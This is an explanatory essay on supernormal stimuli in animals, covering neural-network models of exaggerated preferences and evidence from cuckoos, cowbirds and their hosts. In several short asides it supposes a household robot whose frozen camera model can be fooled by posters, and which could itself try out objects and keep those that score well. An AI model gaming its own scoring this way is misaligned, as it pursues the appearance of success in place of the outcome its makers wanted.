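The psychologist John Staddon argued in 1975 that inherited responses could end up lopsided for a similar reason. A bird that treats pebbles as eggs wastes effort, so selection should weaken its response to objects that are too small, which act like Hanson's unrewarded light. But if no egg in the history of the species was ever twice the normal size, no bird was ever worse off for preferring one that big, and selection had no reason to weaken that preference.

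Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes a 1993 experiment in which the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used a simple artificial neural network to model a female bird's perception. The input represented a male with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented her response. They trained networks to tell long tails from short ones using a procedure that mimicked natural selection. The trained networks could respond more strongly to exaggerated tails than to the ones they had evolved to recognise, although nothing had selected for that preference.

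Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) later used a small game to work through the logic in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*. An actor, such as a male bird, is either present or absent. A reactor, such as a female deciding how much to invest in breeding, chooses an effort $e$. When the actor is present, the actor gains $e$ and the reactor gains $e - e^2$. The reactor does best at $e = 0.5$, but the actor always gains more from a higher effort.

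If the reactor simply knows whether the actor is there, selection holds the reactor's effort at 0.5. The team then let actors take on different appearances and gave reactors a separate inherited response to each one. They simulated 100 actors and 100 reactors for 15,000 generations, with mutations in 1% of each new generation. The effort was stable with one possible appearance but kept fluctuating with two or more, and actors got more effort out of reactors as the number of possible appearances increased.

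A detector's response to an appearance that no actor uses has no effect on reproduction, so mutations can push it up or down freely. At any time, some of these unused responses will be above 0.5. When an actor happens to mutate into one of those appearances, that appearance spreads quickly. Selection then lowers the response to it, while other responses drift upward.

This version of the game explains why animals have weaknesses, but not why they prefer exaggerated features. Each response has its own cell in a table and drifts independently, so a smaller tail is as likely to work next as a bigger one. For animals to prefer bigger versions of familiar things, their responses to similar stimuli have to be linked.

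Real nervous systems must link their responses to different stimuli, because a table with a separate entry for each stimulus would be far too large. Enquist and colleagues point out that even 1,000 receptors that can only be on or off allow $2^{1000}$ patterns, while estimates of the human brain's storage run from $2^{33}$ to $2^{52}$ bits. An animal has to respond to new stimuli with the same machinery it uses for familiar ones, so selection on its responses to familiar stimuli also shapes its responses to new ones. When the team replaced the table with a three-layer neural network, reactors were somewhat harder to exploit, but they were still exploited.

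They also let actors and reactors evolve together for 150,000 generations, then stopped the reactors from evolving in one run, and the actors became better at manipulating them. In another run they stopped the actors from evolving, and the reactors evolved the best possible effort. William Rice had done something similar with live fruit flies in 1996, letting males evolve but not females. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with females that had already mated, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate than those exposed to control males.

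Once the household robot's makers stop training its camera model, the model stays fixed, like the frozen reactor. Posters don't evolve, but the robot could do the selecting itself by trying out objects and keeping those that score well.

### How far can we trust the simple networks?

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution*, doubted that networks this small could support such general conclusions, because they may differ in important ways from the recognition systems of real animals. In particular, their responses to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. Dawkins and Guilford also thought the preference for symmetrical patterns that Enquist and Arak had reported in such networks might be an artefact of how the models were set up. They did not object to more sophisticated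 networks, which do capture known properties of real vision. *Modelling biases and biasing models* adds that participants in the debate had paid only cursory attention to the methods behind these models.

A related objection is that the preference for exaggeration comes mostly from which examples the modellers left out of training. A network that learns to accept long tails and reject short ones is never trained to reject a tail that is too long. If the modellers had included some absurdly long tails among the examples to reject, the network might have responded most to a normal one.

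Supporters of the models can accept most of this, because the same is true of animals. Hanson's pigeons differed only in their training, and all but the control group showed a shift. If animals didn't encounter absurdly long tails as they evolved either, the model is right to leave them out. Supporters also have evidence beyond networks. Ghirlanda and Enquist found that patterns of generalization are largely the same in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, across senses and behaviours, and whether the response is learned or inherited. Lindsay and colleagues are less sure, and list it as an open question whether animals' existing biases are hard-wired or come from learning to tell things apart.

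The objection does rule out using a toy network to predict which exaggerations a particular animal will favour. Those preferences depend on what the animal or its ancestors had to reject, and for most species nobody has a record of that.

Using a bigger network to answer Dawkins and Guilford may create new problems. Enquist and colleagues argue that any device added to correct a bias will have biases too, and that an animal able to perceive more kinds of stimulus can also be exploited in more ways. In their simulations, reactors with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate. Those reactors were still very simple networks, so Dawkins and Guilford's criticism applies to this result too. Much larger networks trained on photographs have since become available, and *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) compares the images that most strongly excite their units to the superstimuli of animal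 research.

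## Do brood parasites win care by exaggeration?

In the simulations by Enquist and colleagues, actors evolved appearances that got reactors to spend more effort than was good for them. Brood parasites, which leave their young for another species (the host) to raise, may be the closest thing to this in nature. About 1% of bird species live this way, according to Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002). A parasitic chick isn't related to the adults that feed it, so it may have less to lose from begging too hard than the hosts' own chicks do. The common cuckoo chick has therefore become a popular example of a supernormal stimulus, with a mouth so red and a voice so insistent that small birds supposedly can't resist feeding it.

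*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a cuckoo takes over a nest. The female arrives in the late afternoon, while the hosts are still laying. In under ten seconds, she removes one of their eggs, lays her own in its place and leaves. Her egg needs about a day less incubation than theirs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

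A parasite could get this care in three ways. It could exaggerate a cue, so that hosts respond more strongly to it than to their own young. It could match a normal cue, so that hosts respond as usual. Or it could evict the hosts' young, leaving them no alternative. Only exaggeration would support the claim that animals prefer fakes. A parasite that matches a cue is like the poster that scores the same as a smiling family member, and one that evicts its rivals is like a poster in an empty house. The cuckoo clearly evicts its rivals, but it still has to get enough food from the hosts afterwards.

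### Sounding like a whole brood

A cuckoo chick needs about as much food as four young reed warblers. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether the chick's size alone was enough to make reed warblers bring that much. They replaced each brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks much less than they would feed a cuckoo, and about as often as a single chick of their own.

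The cuckoo chick's calls led the warblers to feed it more. A lone reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while one cuckoo chick calls 5.6 times. When the team played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside a blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they fed a cuckoo chick. Recordings of a reed warbler brood worked just as well. Both recordings also made warblers bring more food to their own broods, but a recording of a single warbler chick did not.

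The cuckoo's call only equalled the recording of a real brood, whereas an exaggerated version of a brood's call should have outdone it. This seems odd, because the cuckoo calls faster than a brood does. Kilner, Noble and Davies offered an explanation in 1999, which Kilner discusses in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*. Reed warbler parents decide how much food to bring by combining the open mouths, or gapes, they see with the calls they hear. A cuckoo has only one gape, but its rapid calling makes up for the missing ones, so it gets as much care as a brood.

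A simple score shows how this could work. Suppose that parents give equal weight to the number of gapes $g$ and the number of calls per second $r$, each measured against a normal brood of four:

$$F = \frac{g}{4} + \frac{r}{3.6}$$

| In the nest | Gapes | Calls per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reed warblers | 4 | 3.6 | 2.00 |
| One cuckoo | 1 | 5.6 | 1.81 |
| One blackbird | 1 | about 1 | 0.53 |
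| One reed warbler | 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The equal weights are only an assumption, and a cuckoo's gape is bigger than a warbler's, which would bring the cuckoo's score closer to 2. But the example shows how a parasite can exaggerate one cue and still be no more attractive overall than the real thing. It also shows that a better fake is possible, since four gapes combined with the cuckoo's calling rate would score 2.56.

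Davies gives a reason why cuckoos might not go that far. Hosts will work harder for a while if someone adds chicks to their nest, but they may not be able to keep it up. A cuckoo depends on its hosts for about five weeks, so it may do better with a feeding rate they can sustain.

Whether the cuckoo chick exaggerates depends partly on how exaggeration is defined. It calls almost 19 times as fast as a single warbler chick, but only about 1.6 times as fast as a brood. In the exchange *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour*, Tomas Redondo argues that it makes no functional difference whether a parasite exploits the parents' response to the number, size or hunger of their young. Arnon Lotem accepts that the cuckoo fits Redondo's general model of manipulation, but says it pretends to be several normal chicks instead of one outstanding chick.

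Lotem's distinction is the one that matters for preference. One chick can benefit from only so much extra food, so parents have little reason to keep feeding it more as it begs harder. Four chicks can use far more, so a parasite that passes for four can get more food without seeming better than any real brood. Similarly, if the household robot's score rose with the number of smiling faces in view, a photograph of a crowd could score higher than a single family member even though every face in it was normal.

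Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species that also evicts its nestmates, makes up visually for having only one gape. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes a patch of bare skin on the chick's wing that it shows to the hosts as they bring food. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that the patch is yellow and very similar in colour to the chick's gape. The patches don't look much like mouths to people, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, but the nests are fairly dark. When the researchers covered the patches with black paint, the chicks got less food.

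This is good evidence that a fake mouth works. But the experiment compared chicks with and without the patches, not a fake mouth with a real one, so it can't show that the hosts preferred the fake.

Not every lone parasite imitates a whole brood. Honeyguides are African birds whose chicks kill the host's young soon after hatching, and a single honeyguide chick gets as much food as a whole host brood. In *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, Blair (2024) analysed recordings of two species and found that they sounded like their hosts' chicks, but no more like a brood than like a single chick. Blair also tested whether the calls were exaggeratedly harsh, since harsh sounds signal distress in many mammals. They tended to be harsher than the calls of single host chicks, but the difference wasn't significant. A playback experiment tentatively suggested that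 changing how the calls rose and fell in loudness didn't affect feeding.

Some parasites find a matching call by trial and error. Young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos give several types of call and adjust them according to which ones bring food. When they grow up with a new host, their calls come to resemble those of its young, as ten Cate (2021) describes in *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*. Such a chick could presumably have settled on an exaggerated call, within the range of sounds it can make, if one had worked better.

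The common cuckoo copies its hosts' calls more crudely. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of cuckoos raised by four host species. The structure of the cuckoos' notes did not vary with the host species, even though the hosts' own notes differed in structure.

### Red mouths and loud voices

The cuckoo's red gape is the feature people most often call supernormal. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, reddened the mouths of some chicks in the nests of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, all common cuckoo hosts. The parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the normal chicks beside them. Reddening the mouths of a whole reed warbler brood made no difference either.

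The tests with mixed broods are unusually direct because the parents had to choose between the two kinds of mouth when feeding, but they may not settle the matter. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that earlier experiments on gape colour didn't take account of how birds see. A mouth that looks cuckoo-red to a person may not look that way to a robin. Noble and colleagues also thought that mouth colour might matter under some conditions, although it had little influence on feeding in these three species.

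Calls provide better evidence for exaggeration. The shiny cowbird, a South American parasite with more than 100 host species, has a tremulous begging call unlike the simple call of a young house wren, one of its regular hosts. In 2013 Ros Gloag and Alex Kacelnik played the cowbird call to house wrens and to great tits, a European species that has never encountered cowbirds. Both species fed more often, and according to Blair the great tits responded more strongly to the cowbird call than to their own chicks. The great tits can't have evolved a response to cowbirds, so the call must have exploited one they already had.

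But playback experiments measure how hard parents work, and the extra food went to real chicks. A great tit that brings more caterpillars to its own brood when it hears recorded cowbird calls responds strongly to a fake, but does not choose it over a real chick. The same is true of the reed warblers that worked harder when they heard cuckoo calls beside their own broods.

Cowbird calls don't work on every host. Blair cites a 2018 study in which the shiny cowbird's calls did not increase feeding by baywings, another South American host. Baywings did feed more in response to calls of the screaming cowbird, which specialises in baywings and sounds much more like their young. In North America, Rivers and colleagues (2014) found that Bell's vireos fed a single foreign chick significantly less than a normal brood of four vireos, and concluded that the lone chick was an inadequate stimulus.

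Even when a parasite's begging is exaggerated, it may not have evolved to exploit hosts. Rivers, Blundell and colleagues (2013), in *The exaggerated begging behaviour of an obligate avian brood parasite*, found that a closely related non-parasitic bird begs in the same exaggerated way, so the behaviour may be older than the parasitism.

### The swallows that fed less

For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), Li Tian and colleagues ran an experiment on barn swallows in a nature reserve in northeastern China in 2019, 2021 and 2023. They used 17 nests in the first year, 28 in the second and up to 48 in the third. They fixed a speaker within 30 cm of each nest and filmed the parents for an hour with the speaker silent, then for an hour with each type of recording, played in random order.

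One recording was of swallow chicks and another was of cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, the cuckoo's main host in the area. In 2023 the team added a recording of a cuckoo raised by swallows. The swallows' own chicks were in the nest throughout, so the recordings added to their real begging.

Male swallows fed their chicks less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females fed less often during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos, but the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo didn't significantly change how often they fed. The researchers suggest that some females may have been compensating for their mates. They conclude that the cuckoo's call isn't a universal supernormal stimulus, and that a signal adapted to the usual hosts can have the opposite effect on an unusual one.

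It seems fairly safe to conclude that the calls didn't help, but the evidence that they did harm is weaker. The hour of silence always came first, so the later drop could partly reflect the time of day or the parents' reaction to the equipment, although the team tried to allow for time and order in its statistical model. The comparison with swallow calls avoids this problem, but the cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow ones. The recordings of warbler-raised cuckoos were about 3.5 decibels quieter, with less than half the sound power, and the recording of the swallow-raised cuckoo was about 6.3 decibels quieter, with about a quarter of the power. The swallow-raised recording also came from one chick, which was about 20 days old, while the swallow chicks were 11 days old.

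It is also unclear whether the experiment could have detected a call that increases feeding. Playing swallow calls should have made the chicks seem hungrier, but it had no consistent effect on feeding compared with silence. Males' feeding differed between swallow calls and silence when the team combined all three years, but not when it analysed 2023 and the earlier years separately.

Red-winged blackbirds complicate the explanation that cuckoo calls work only on usual hosts. These North American birds have no history with the common cuckoo, yet in a 2021 experiment by Donglai Li and Mark Hauber, they brought more food in response to its calls than to those of the brown-headed cowbird, which does parasitise them. It is therefore hard to predict from a species' history whether a new call will work on it. Biologists also know much less about chicks than about eggs, which have been the focus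 of most research on the contest between parasites and hosts, according to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa*.

### How much exaggeration can hosts tolerate?

A parasite that exaggerates also makes itself easier to recognise. In 2001 Øistein Holen and colleagues used game theory to work out when hosts should tolerate exaggeration. In their model, hosts accept a parasite only if its signal is below a certain intensity, which depends on how common parasites are.

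A simplified version of the reasoning shows why. Suppose that parasites occupy a share $p$ of nests. A host could refuse to feed any chick that begs unusually hard, but then it will sometimes refuse its own hungriest young, at an average cost of $k$ in each nest without a parasite. In a nest with a parasite, refusing saves the host a loss of $L(s)$, which grows with the intensity $s$ of the parasite's begging because the host works harder. Accepting every chick is the better policy as long as $p\,L(s)$ is less than $(1-p)\,k$, or

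$$L(s) < k\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Davies reports that cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain. At that rate, a host should accept a loss of up to 15.7 times $k$. At Davies's fenland site, the rate in 1985 was 22%, which lowers the limit to about 3.5 times $k$.

Holen and colleagues found only one stable outcome, in which hosts accept every begging chick and parasites beg at whatever intensity benefits them most. This outcome lasts only if that intensity is below the threshold. Above it, hosts that reject the most intense beggars leave more offspring, so rejection spreads. Exaggeration can therefore persist only where parasites are rare enough.

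This threshold comes from selection over many generations, so it doesn't predict that a warbler will suddenly stop feeding a chick that gets too loud. It also doesn't explain the barn swallows' behaviour. An earlier survey of the reserve found no cuckoos in 349 swallow nests, so the threshold there should have been very high. The swallows may not have recognised the calls as begging.

The makers of the household robot face a similar trade-off. If posters rarely cause trouble, a stricter detector that sometimes rejects real smiles could do more harm than the posters.

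### Removing the alternative

By the time reed warblers are feeding an enormous cuckoo, their own young are gone, so the feeding doesn't show that they prefer the cuckoo. Davies notes that these hosts will accept any foreign chick in the nest, so the cuckoo may need no special stimulus, though its calls affect how much food they bring. Tanaka and Ueda point out that a chick that evicts its nestmates ends up with less food, since a lone chick attracts less than a brood would. The parasites' rapid calls and false mouths appear to make up for the shortfall.

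Brown-headed cowbird chicks usually share the nest with the host's young. They call for food alongside them, which brings more of it, and then take much of what arrives, as Innovations Report describes in *Parasitic cowbirds thrive with a less ruthless strategy than cuckoos*. Gabriela Lichtenstein and Spencer Sealy concluded in 1998 that cowbirds in yellow warbler nests succeed by outcompeting the other chicks, not because they are a supernormal stimulus. A chick that reaches higher or pushes in front can get more food from a parent with no preference, so the amount a cowbird gets doesn't show that the host prefers it.

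The great spotted cuckoo, which mostly parasitises magpies, doesn't evict the host's young either. Its fledglings sometimes beg from magpies that didn't raise them. Soler, Pérez-Contreras and colleagues studied this in southern Spain, where cuckoos had parasitised 57% of magpie nests (*Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, 2014).

The team first caught 15 young cuckoos that had left the nest about 20 days earlier. They released seven where they had caught them and moved the other eight an average of 7 km away. Over the next two weeks, they found one dead bird in each group. No one has seen cuckoos of this age feed themselves, so the relocated birds had presumably found new magpies to feed them.

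The researchers then followed tagged cuckoos for about 350 hours and recorded 374 feedings. Magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of them, and all of these magpies had raised only cuckoos that season. The team saw such feedings in only nine of the 19 broods it could follow reliably.

In the most useful experiment on preference, researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo and a recording of begging calls near 45 groups of magpies raising young cuckoos and 11 groups raising their own young. Magpies with cuckoos brought food to the stuffed bird in 23% of trials and attacked it in 19%. Magpies with their own young never tried to feed it and attacked it in 70% of trials.

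Soler and colleagues argue that this counts against the supernormal stimulus hypothesis, because a supernormal stimulus should work whatever the magpies' social situation. That seems too strict. As with the gulls that avoided giant rings, a strong attraction could be outweighed by a competing response, in this case aggression. The stuffed cuckoo's beak was also closed, so it lacked a visual cue that a real begging chick provides. The experiment does show that a begging call that got food from some magpies got none from magpies with their own young to look after.

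By contrast, Soler's group reported in 1995 that magpies favoured great spotted cuckoo chicks when feeding the young in their nests. This may be the strongest case of parents favouring a parasite over their own young. But Davies says parasites may do well alongside host chicks because they are larger, beg more selfishly or have supernormal gapes. To show that exaggeration was responsible, an experimenter would have to offer magpies a cuckoo and a magpie chick of the same size, begging equally hard from equally good positions, and vary only the gape.

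## Why do hosts reject foreign eggs yet feed foreign chicks?

Reed warblers will feed almost any chick in their nest, but they are choosier about eggs. In the mid-1980s, Davies and colleagues put model eggs in nests at Wicken Fen in England, and the warblers rejected eggs unlike their own at 75% of nests. Most cuckoo eggs look far more like warbler eggs than cuckoo chicks look like warbler chicks, yet the warblers feed the cuckoo chicks.

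### How hosts recognise eggs

Hosts learn what their own eggs look like, then reject eggs that differ in background colour, spots or size. In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo host coevolution* (1995), Arnon Lotem, Hiroshi Nakamura and Amotz Zahavi found that a host's earlier exposure to its own eggs affected which eggs it rejected. They compared this to imprinting, the rapid early learning that leads a gosling to follow its mother.

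A bird that has never seen its own eggs would then have nothing to compare a foreign egg with. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports the result in its title and finds that older hosts discriminate better. But Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, points out that first-year birds of many host species often reject foreign eggs, and that most studies have found no effect of a female's age. Some hosts probably inherit at least a rough template of their own eggs.

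A host can recognise a foreign egg more easily if her own eggs look alike and differ from those of other females. Biologists call such markings signatures, because a person's signature also varies little but differs from other people's. Davies reports that some hosts' eggs have both features, though these may have evolved as a defence against females of the same species laying in each other's nests. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi found that younger females laid more variable clutches, which would make a foreign egg harder for them to spot.

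Cuckoos have responded by mimicking their hosts' eggs. Each race of the common cuckoo specialises in one host and lays a distinctive type of egg. According to *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, hosts of the best mimics reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of the poorer mimics reject 0–40%. Dunnocks reject none, and the cuckoos that use them lay a pale brown, spotted egg among the dunnock's plain turquoise ones.

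Cuckoo eggs may exaggerate features of host eggs, which could work better than copying them perfectly. Davies notes that cuckoo eggs tend to be larger and more finely speckled than host eggs, and herring gulls preferred dummy eggs with the same two features. But gulls aren't cuckoo hosts, and cuckoos are bigger than most of their hosts, which is enough to explain a somewhat larger egg.

### What a wrong rejection costs

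A host that rejects eggs will sometimes throw out its own. Davies and two colleagues calculated the consequences for reed warblers. A normal nest contains four eggs. A cuckoo replaces one with its own egg, and the cuckoo chick later destroys the other three. A pair that accepts every egg therefore keeps all four of its own in a safe nest and loses all four in a parasitised one.

Now take a pair that tries to reject a cuckoo egg that closely matches its own. It picks the wrong egg 30% of the time, and then the cuckoo still hatches. When it picks the right one, it also cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5. The average over both outcomes is 1.75. In a safe nest the same pair makes the same mistakes and keeps an average of 3.6 eggs. If cuckoos parasitise a share $p$ of nests, rejecting is better when

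$$3.6\,(1-p) + 1.75\,p > 4\,(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 19%. Cuckoos usually parasitise a smaller share of reed warbler nests than that, and the warblers accepted 97% of the model eggs that matched their own. When the researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. The warblers seem to become stricter when they have reason to expect a cuckoo. At Wicken Fen, parasitism fell from 22% to between 2% and 6% over about a decade, and the share of nests where warblers rejected badly matching eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behaviour.

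### Why learning chicks can backfire

In 1993 Lotem argued that a host of the common cuckoo does better if it never learns to recognise its own chicks. In a simplified version of his argument, a bird breeds three times in its life, and each nest has a 20% chance of being taken over by a cuckoo. The bird raises one brood from a normal nest and none from one that is taken over. If it accepts every chick, it raises 3 × 0.8, or 2.4 broods on average.

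Another bird learns from its first brood what its young look like, and rejects any chick that looks different from then on. If the first nest has no cuckoo, the bird learns correctly and can reject a cuckoo in a later nest. That rescued breeding attempt is worth a fraction $r$ of a normal brood. But if the first nest has a cuckoo, the cuckoo is the only chick the bird sees, so it learns to recognize cuckoos as its own. In later years it feeds cuckoos and rejects its real young.

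| What the bird does | First nest safe (80%) | Cuckoo in first nest (20%) | Average broods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Learns its chicks | 2.6 + 0.4*r* | 0 | 2.08 + 0.32*r* |
| Learns its eggs | 2.6 + 0.4*r* | 1.6 | 2.4 + 0.32*r* |

Learning to recognize chicks benefits a host only if $r$ is greater than 1, but a rescued breeding attempt can't be worth more than a normal one. It is usually worth much less, because the host's own eggs are gone by the time the cuckoo is alone in the nest, so rejecting the chick only gives the host a chance to start again.

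More cuckoos wouldn't change this. Learning helps when the first nest is safe and a later one isn't, and it hurts when the first nest has a cuckoo and a later one is safe. For any given later nest, these two cases are equally likely at any rate of parasitism, but the first gains $r$ and the second loses a whole brood. With $n$ breeding attempts and a parasitism rate of $p$, the bird that learns its chicks falls short of the one that accepts everything by

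$$(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)\,(1-r)$$

Eggs are safer to learn because the cuckoo's egg lies among the host's own. A first-time breeder with a cuckoo egg in its nest learns both types, so it later accepts cuckoo eggs but doesn't reject its own. The last row of the table leaves out mistaken rejections, which can cancel the advantage, as they do for reed warblers where cuckoos are rare.

### Is that the whole explanation?

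The argument predicts that hosts should learn to recognise their chicks more readily when the parasite leaves some of them alive, since they would then learn both their own chicks and the parasite's. Davies finds some support for this in the parasites, which more often resemble the host's chicks when they grow up beside them. Young *Vidua* finches, for example, have mouth patterns like those of their nestmates. But the prediction fits the hosts' behaviour poorly. *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts of nonevicting avian brood parasites be favoured* used a model to show that learning can benefit hosts whose chicks survive alongside the parasite, yet it notes that these hosts generally don't reject parasitic chicks.

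Grim's main objection is that Lotem's model applies only if hosts have to learn to recognise their chicks. A host with an inherited template could reject a cuckoo chick in its first nest, with no risk of learning the wrong chick as its own. Grim favours another explanation, the "rarer enemy" effect. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and the host throws out nine in ten of their eggs, a cuckoo chick hatches in only 2% of nests. Selection then has much less opportunity to favour hosts that can recognise one. On this view, chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that fail to reject cuckoo eggs.

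Dunnocks are a problem for Grim's explanation. They accept every cuckoo egg, so they meet plenty of cuckoo chicks, but they feed those too. Lotem's argument easily accounts for this. So would evolutionary lag, if dunnocks became hosts too recently to have evolved defences such as rejecting eggs or chicks.

### Hosts that reject chicks

Superb fairy-wrens, which are small Australian birds, ejected only 10.6% of odd-looking model eggs, according to *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*. But Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* that the wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick. They never deserted their own broods.

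One cue for rejection may be that a chick is alone in the nest. The University of Cape Town reports that fairy-wrens often reject their own chick if only one egg hatches, and do so more often in years with many cuckoos. Reed warblers may use a similar shortcut, since some abandon a cuckoo chick that has needed care for an unusually long time. Neither rule requires the host to know what its own chick looks like. But being alone can't explain why the fairy-wrens treated the two cuckoo species differently. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, while the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally, so the specialist has probably evolved something that makes it more acceptable to them.

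Hosts that abandon a nest can't save the chicks the cuckoo has already thrown out, but gerygones, small warblers from Australia and the Pacific, can sometimes save theirs by removing the cuckoo first. *The co-evolution of bronze-cuckoos (Chalcites spp.) and their hosts* (Sato, 2013) includes a 2010 study of this by Sato and colleagues. They filmed 22 nests of large-billed gerygones in Darwin for 523 hours and saw parents drag live chicks out of five. The parents removed only a cuckoo at two nests, only a chick of their own at two, and both at one. In one case the parents threw out their own chick and a cuckoo went on to fledge.

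The parents in these films made so many mistakes that we can't conclude the behaviour benefits them. The evidence from mangrove gerygones is better. Grim describes a study by Tokue and Ueda in which parents threw out cuckoo chicks soon after they hatched and made no mistakes, although the sample was small.

Sato thinks gerygones escape Lotem's trap because their own chicks sometimes hatch before the cuckoo can evict them, and may stay in the nest with it for several days. Some first-time breeders with a cuckoo in the nest could therefore still learn their own young. If this happens to a share $l$ of them, a bird in the example above that learns its chicks raises

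$$2.08 + 0.32r + 0.32l + 0.08lr$$

If a rescued attempt is worth half a normal brood, learning has a net benefit when $l$ is above 0.44. Half is a reasonable estimate of that worth for a gerygone that lays two eggs and loses one when the cuckoo lays. Grim doubts that gerygones learn this way, because they have so little time to see their own chicks, but can't rule it out.

Sato also suggests why a gerygone might accept the egg and then reject the chick. A second cuckoo sometimes lays in the same nest and removes an egg to make room. If the first cuckoo's egg is still there, the second cuckoo may take it instead of a host egg. When the choice is random, keeping the first cuckoo's egg in a clutch of $C$ eggs saves an average of $1/C$ of a host egg, which is half an egg in a clutch of two but only a quarter in a clutch of four. However, few studies have recorded one cuckoo removing another's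 egg.

### The most reliable rejecters

Attisano (2026) reviews a series of studies of fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia, where they are the shining bronze-cuckoo's only host. The gerygones always reject the cuckoo chick, usually within a day of hatching, and never reject their own chicks by mistake. Gerygone chicks come in a bright and a dark form, sometimes in the same nest, which makes the cuckoo harder to pick out.

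Their earlier defences don't work. They attack model cuckoos near the nest, but the pairs that attacked were parasitised as often as those that didn't. They also never remove cuckoo eggs, which are about 20% larger than their own. When Attisano and colleagues added artificial eggs, the birds threw out half-sized ones of any colour but none the size of a real egg. Attisano concludes that they recognise cuckoo eggs but can't get their beaks around them. It seems likely that the eggs are too big to grip. Whether the birds recognise them is less certain, since they also threw out small eggs coloured like their own, which suggests they were reacting to size.

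The team then tested which cues parents use to recognise a cuckoo chick. Parents more often rejected chicks moved from other nests if the researchers had removed their down, or had put them in before the first chick of the brood hatched. Parents rejected artificial chicks of any colour less often than real ones. Calls probably develop too late to help parents recognise a cuckoo chick. Attisano, Sato and colleagues point out in *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (2018) that begging calls usually take on a definite structure only when chicks are three or four days old.

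American coots, water birds that lay in each other's nests, also use timing, but they learn from it. Foreign chicks are particularly hard for them to spot because they belong to the same species. *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasites* (Shizuka and Lyon, 2010) reports that coots take the first chicks to hatch each year as a template and compare later ones with it. According to Science News, a clutch of about nine eggs hatches over three to ten days, and the first three chicks are typically the parents' own. The same rule would be disastrous for reed warblers, because the cuckoo hatches first in a parasitised nest.

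### A password learned in the egg

Fairy-wrens may have another way to avoid learning from the wrong chick. *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) shows that females call to their eggs, and that the chicks' begging calls later contain key elements of their mother's call. The team moved eggs between nests to find out whether chicks inherit these elements or learn them. The chicks' calls were more like their foster mother's than their genetic mother's, and cuckoo chicks' calls were the least like the female's.

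Adults also responded more to recordings of chicks hatched in their own nest than to recordings of other fairy-wren chicks or cuckoos. The mother has her call before any chick hatches, so a cuckoo in her first nest can't teach her the wrong call to listen for.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* explains that mothers start calling on the tenth day, which gives their own embryos about five days to learn the call and a cuckoo embryo only two. Hatching early lets the cuckoo evict its rivals but leaves it less time to learn.

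The password can't be very reliable, though, if fairy-wrens abandon only 40% of nests with a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* adds that Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues worked where very few cuckoos lived. Their playbacks show that parents respond differently to the calls, but don't show that a wrong call makes parents desert the nest.

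### How the parasites respond

Biologists call this back-and-forth an arms race, because an improvement on one side favours counter-adaptations on the other. Where hosts reject foreign chicks, cuckoo chicks have evolved to resemble the host's own. In New Caledonia, the cuckoo chick looks partway between the two forms of gerygone chick, which may give it some chance of being accepted in any brood.

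Attisano and colleagues reported in 2025 that the begging calls of shining bronze-cuckoos in Australia, New Caledonia and New Zealand match those of their main host in each region. The match is closer where hosts don't reject cuckoo chicks. A good enough copy would stop hosts from rejecting, so this pattern could still fit the idea that rejection drives mimicry, but it is hard to be sure with only three regions to compare.

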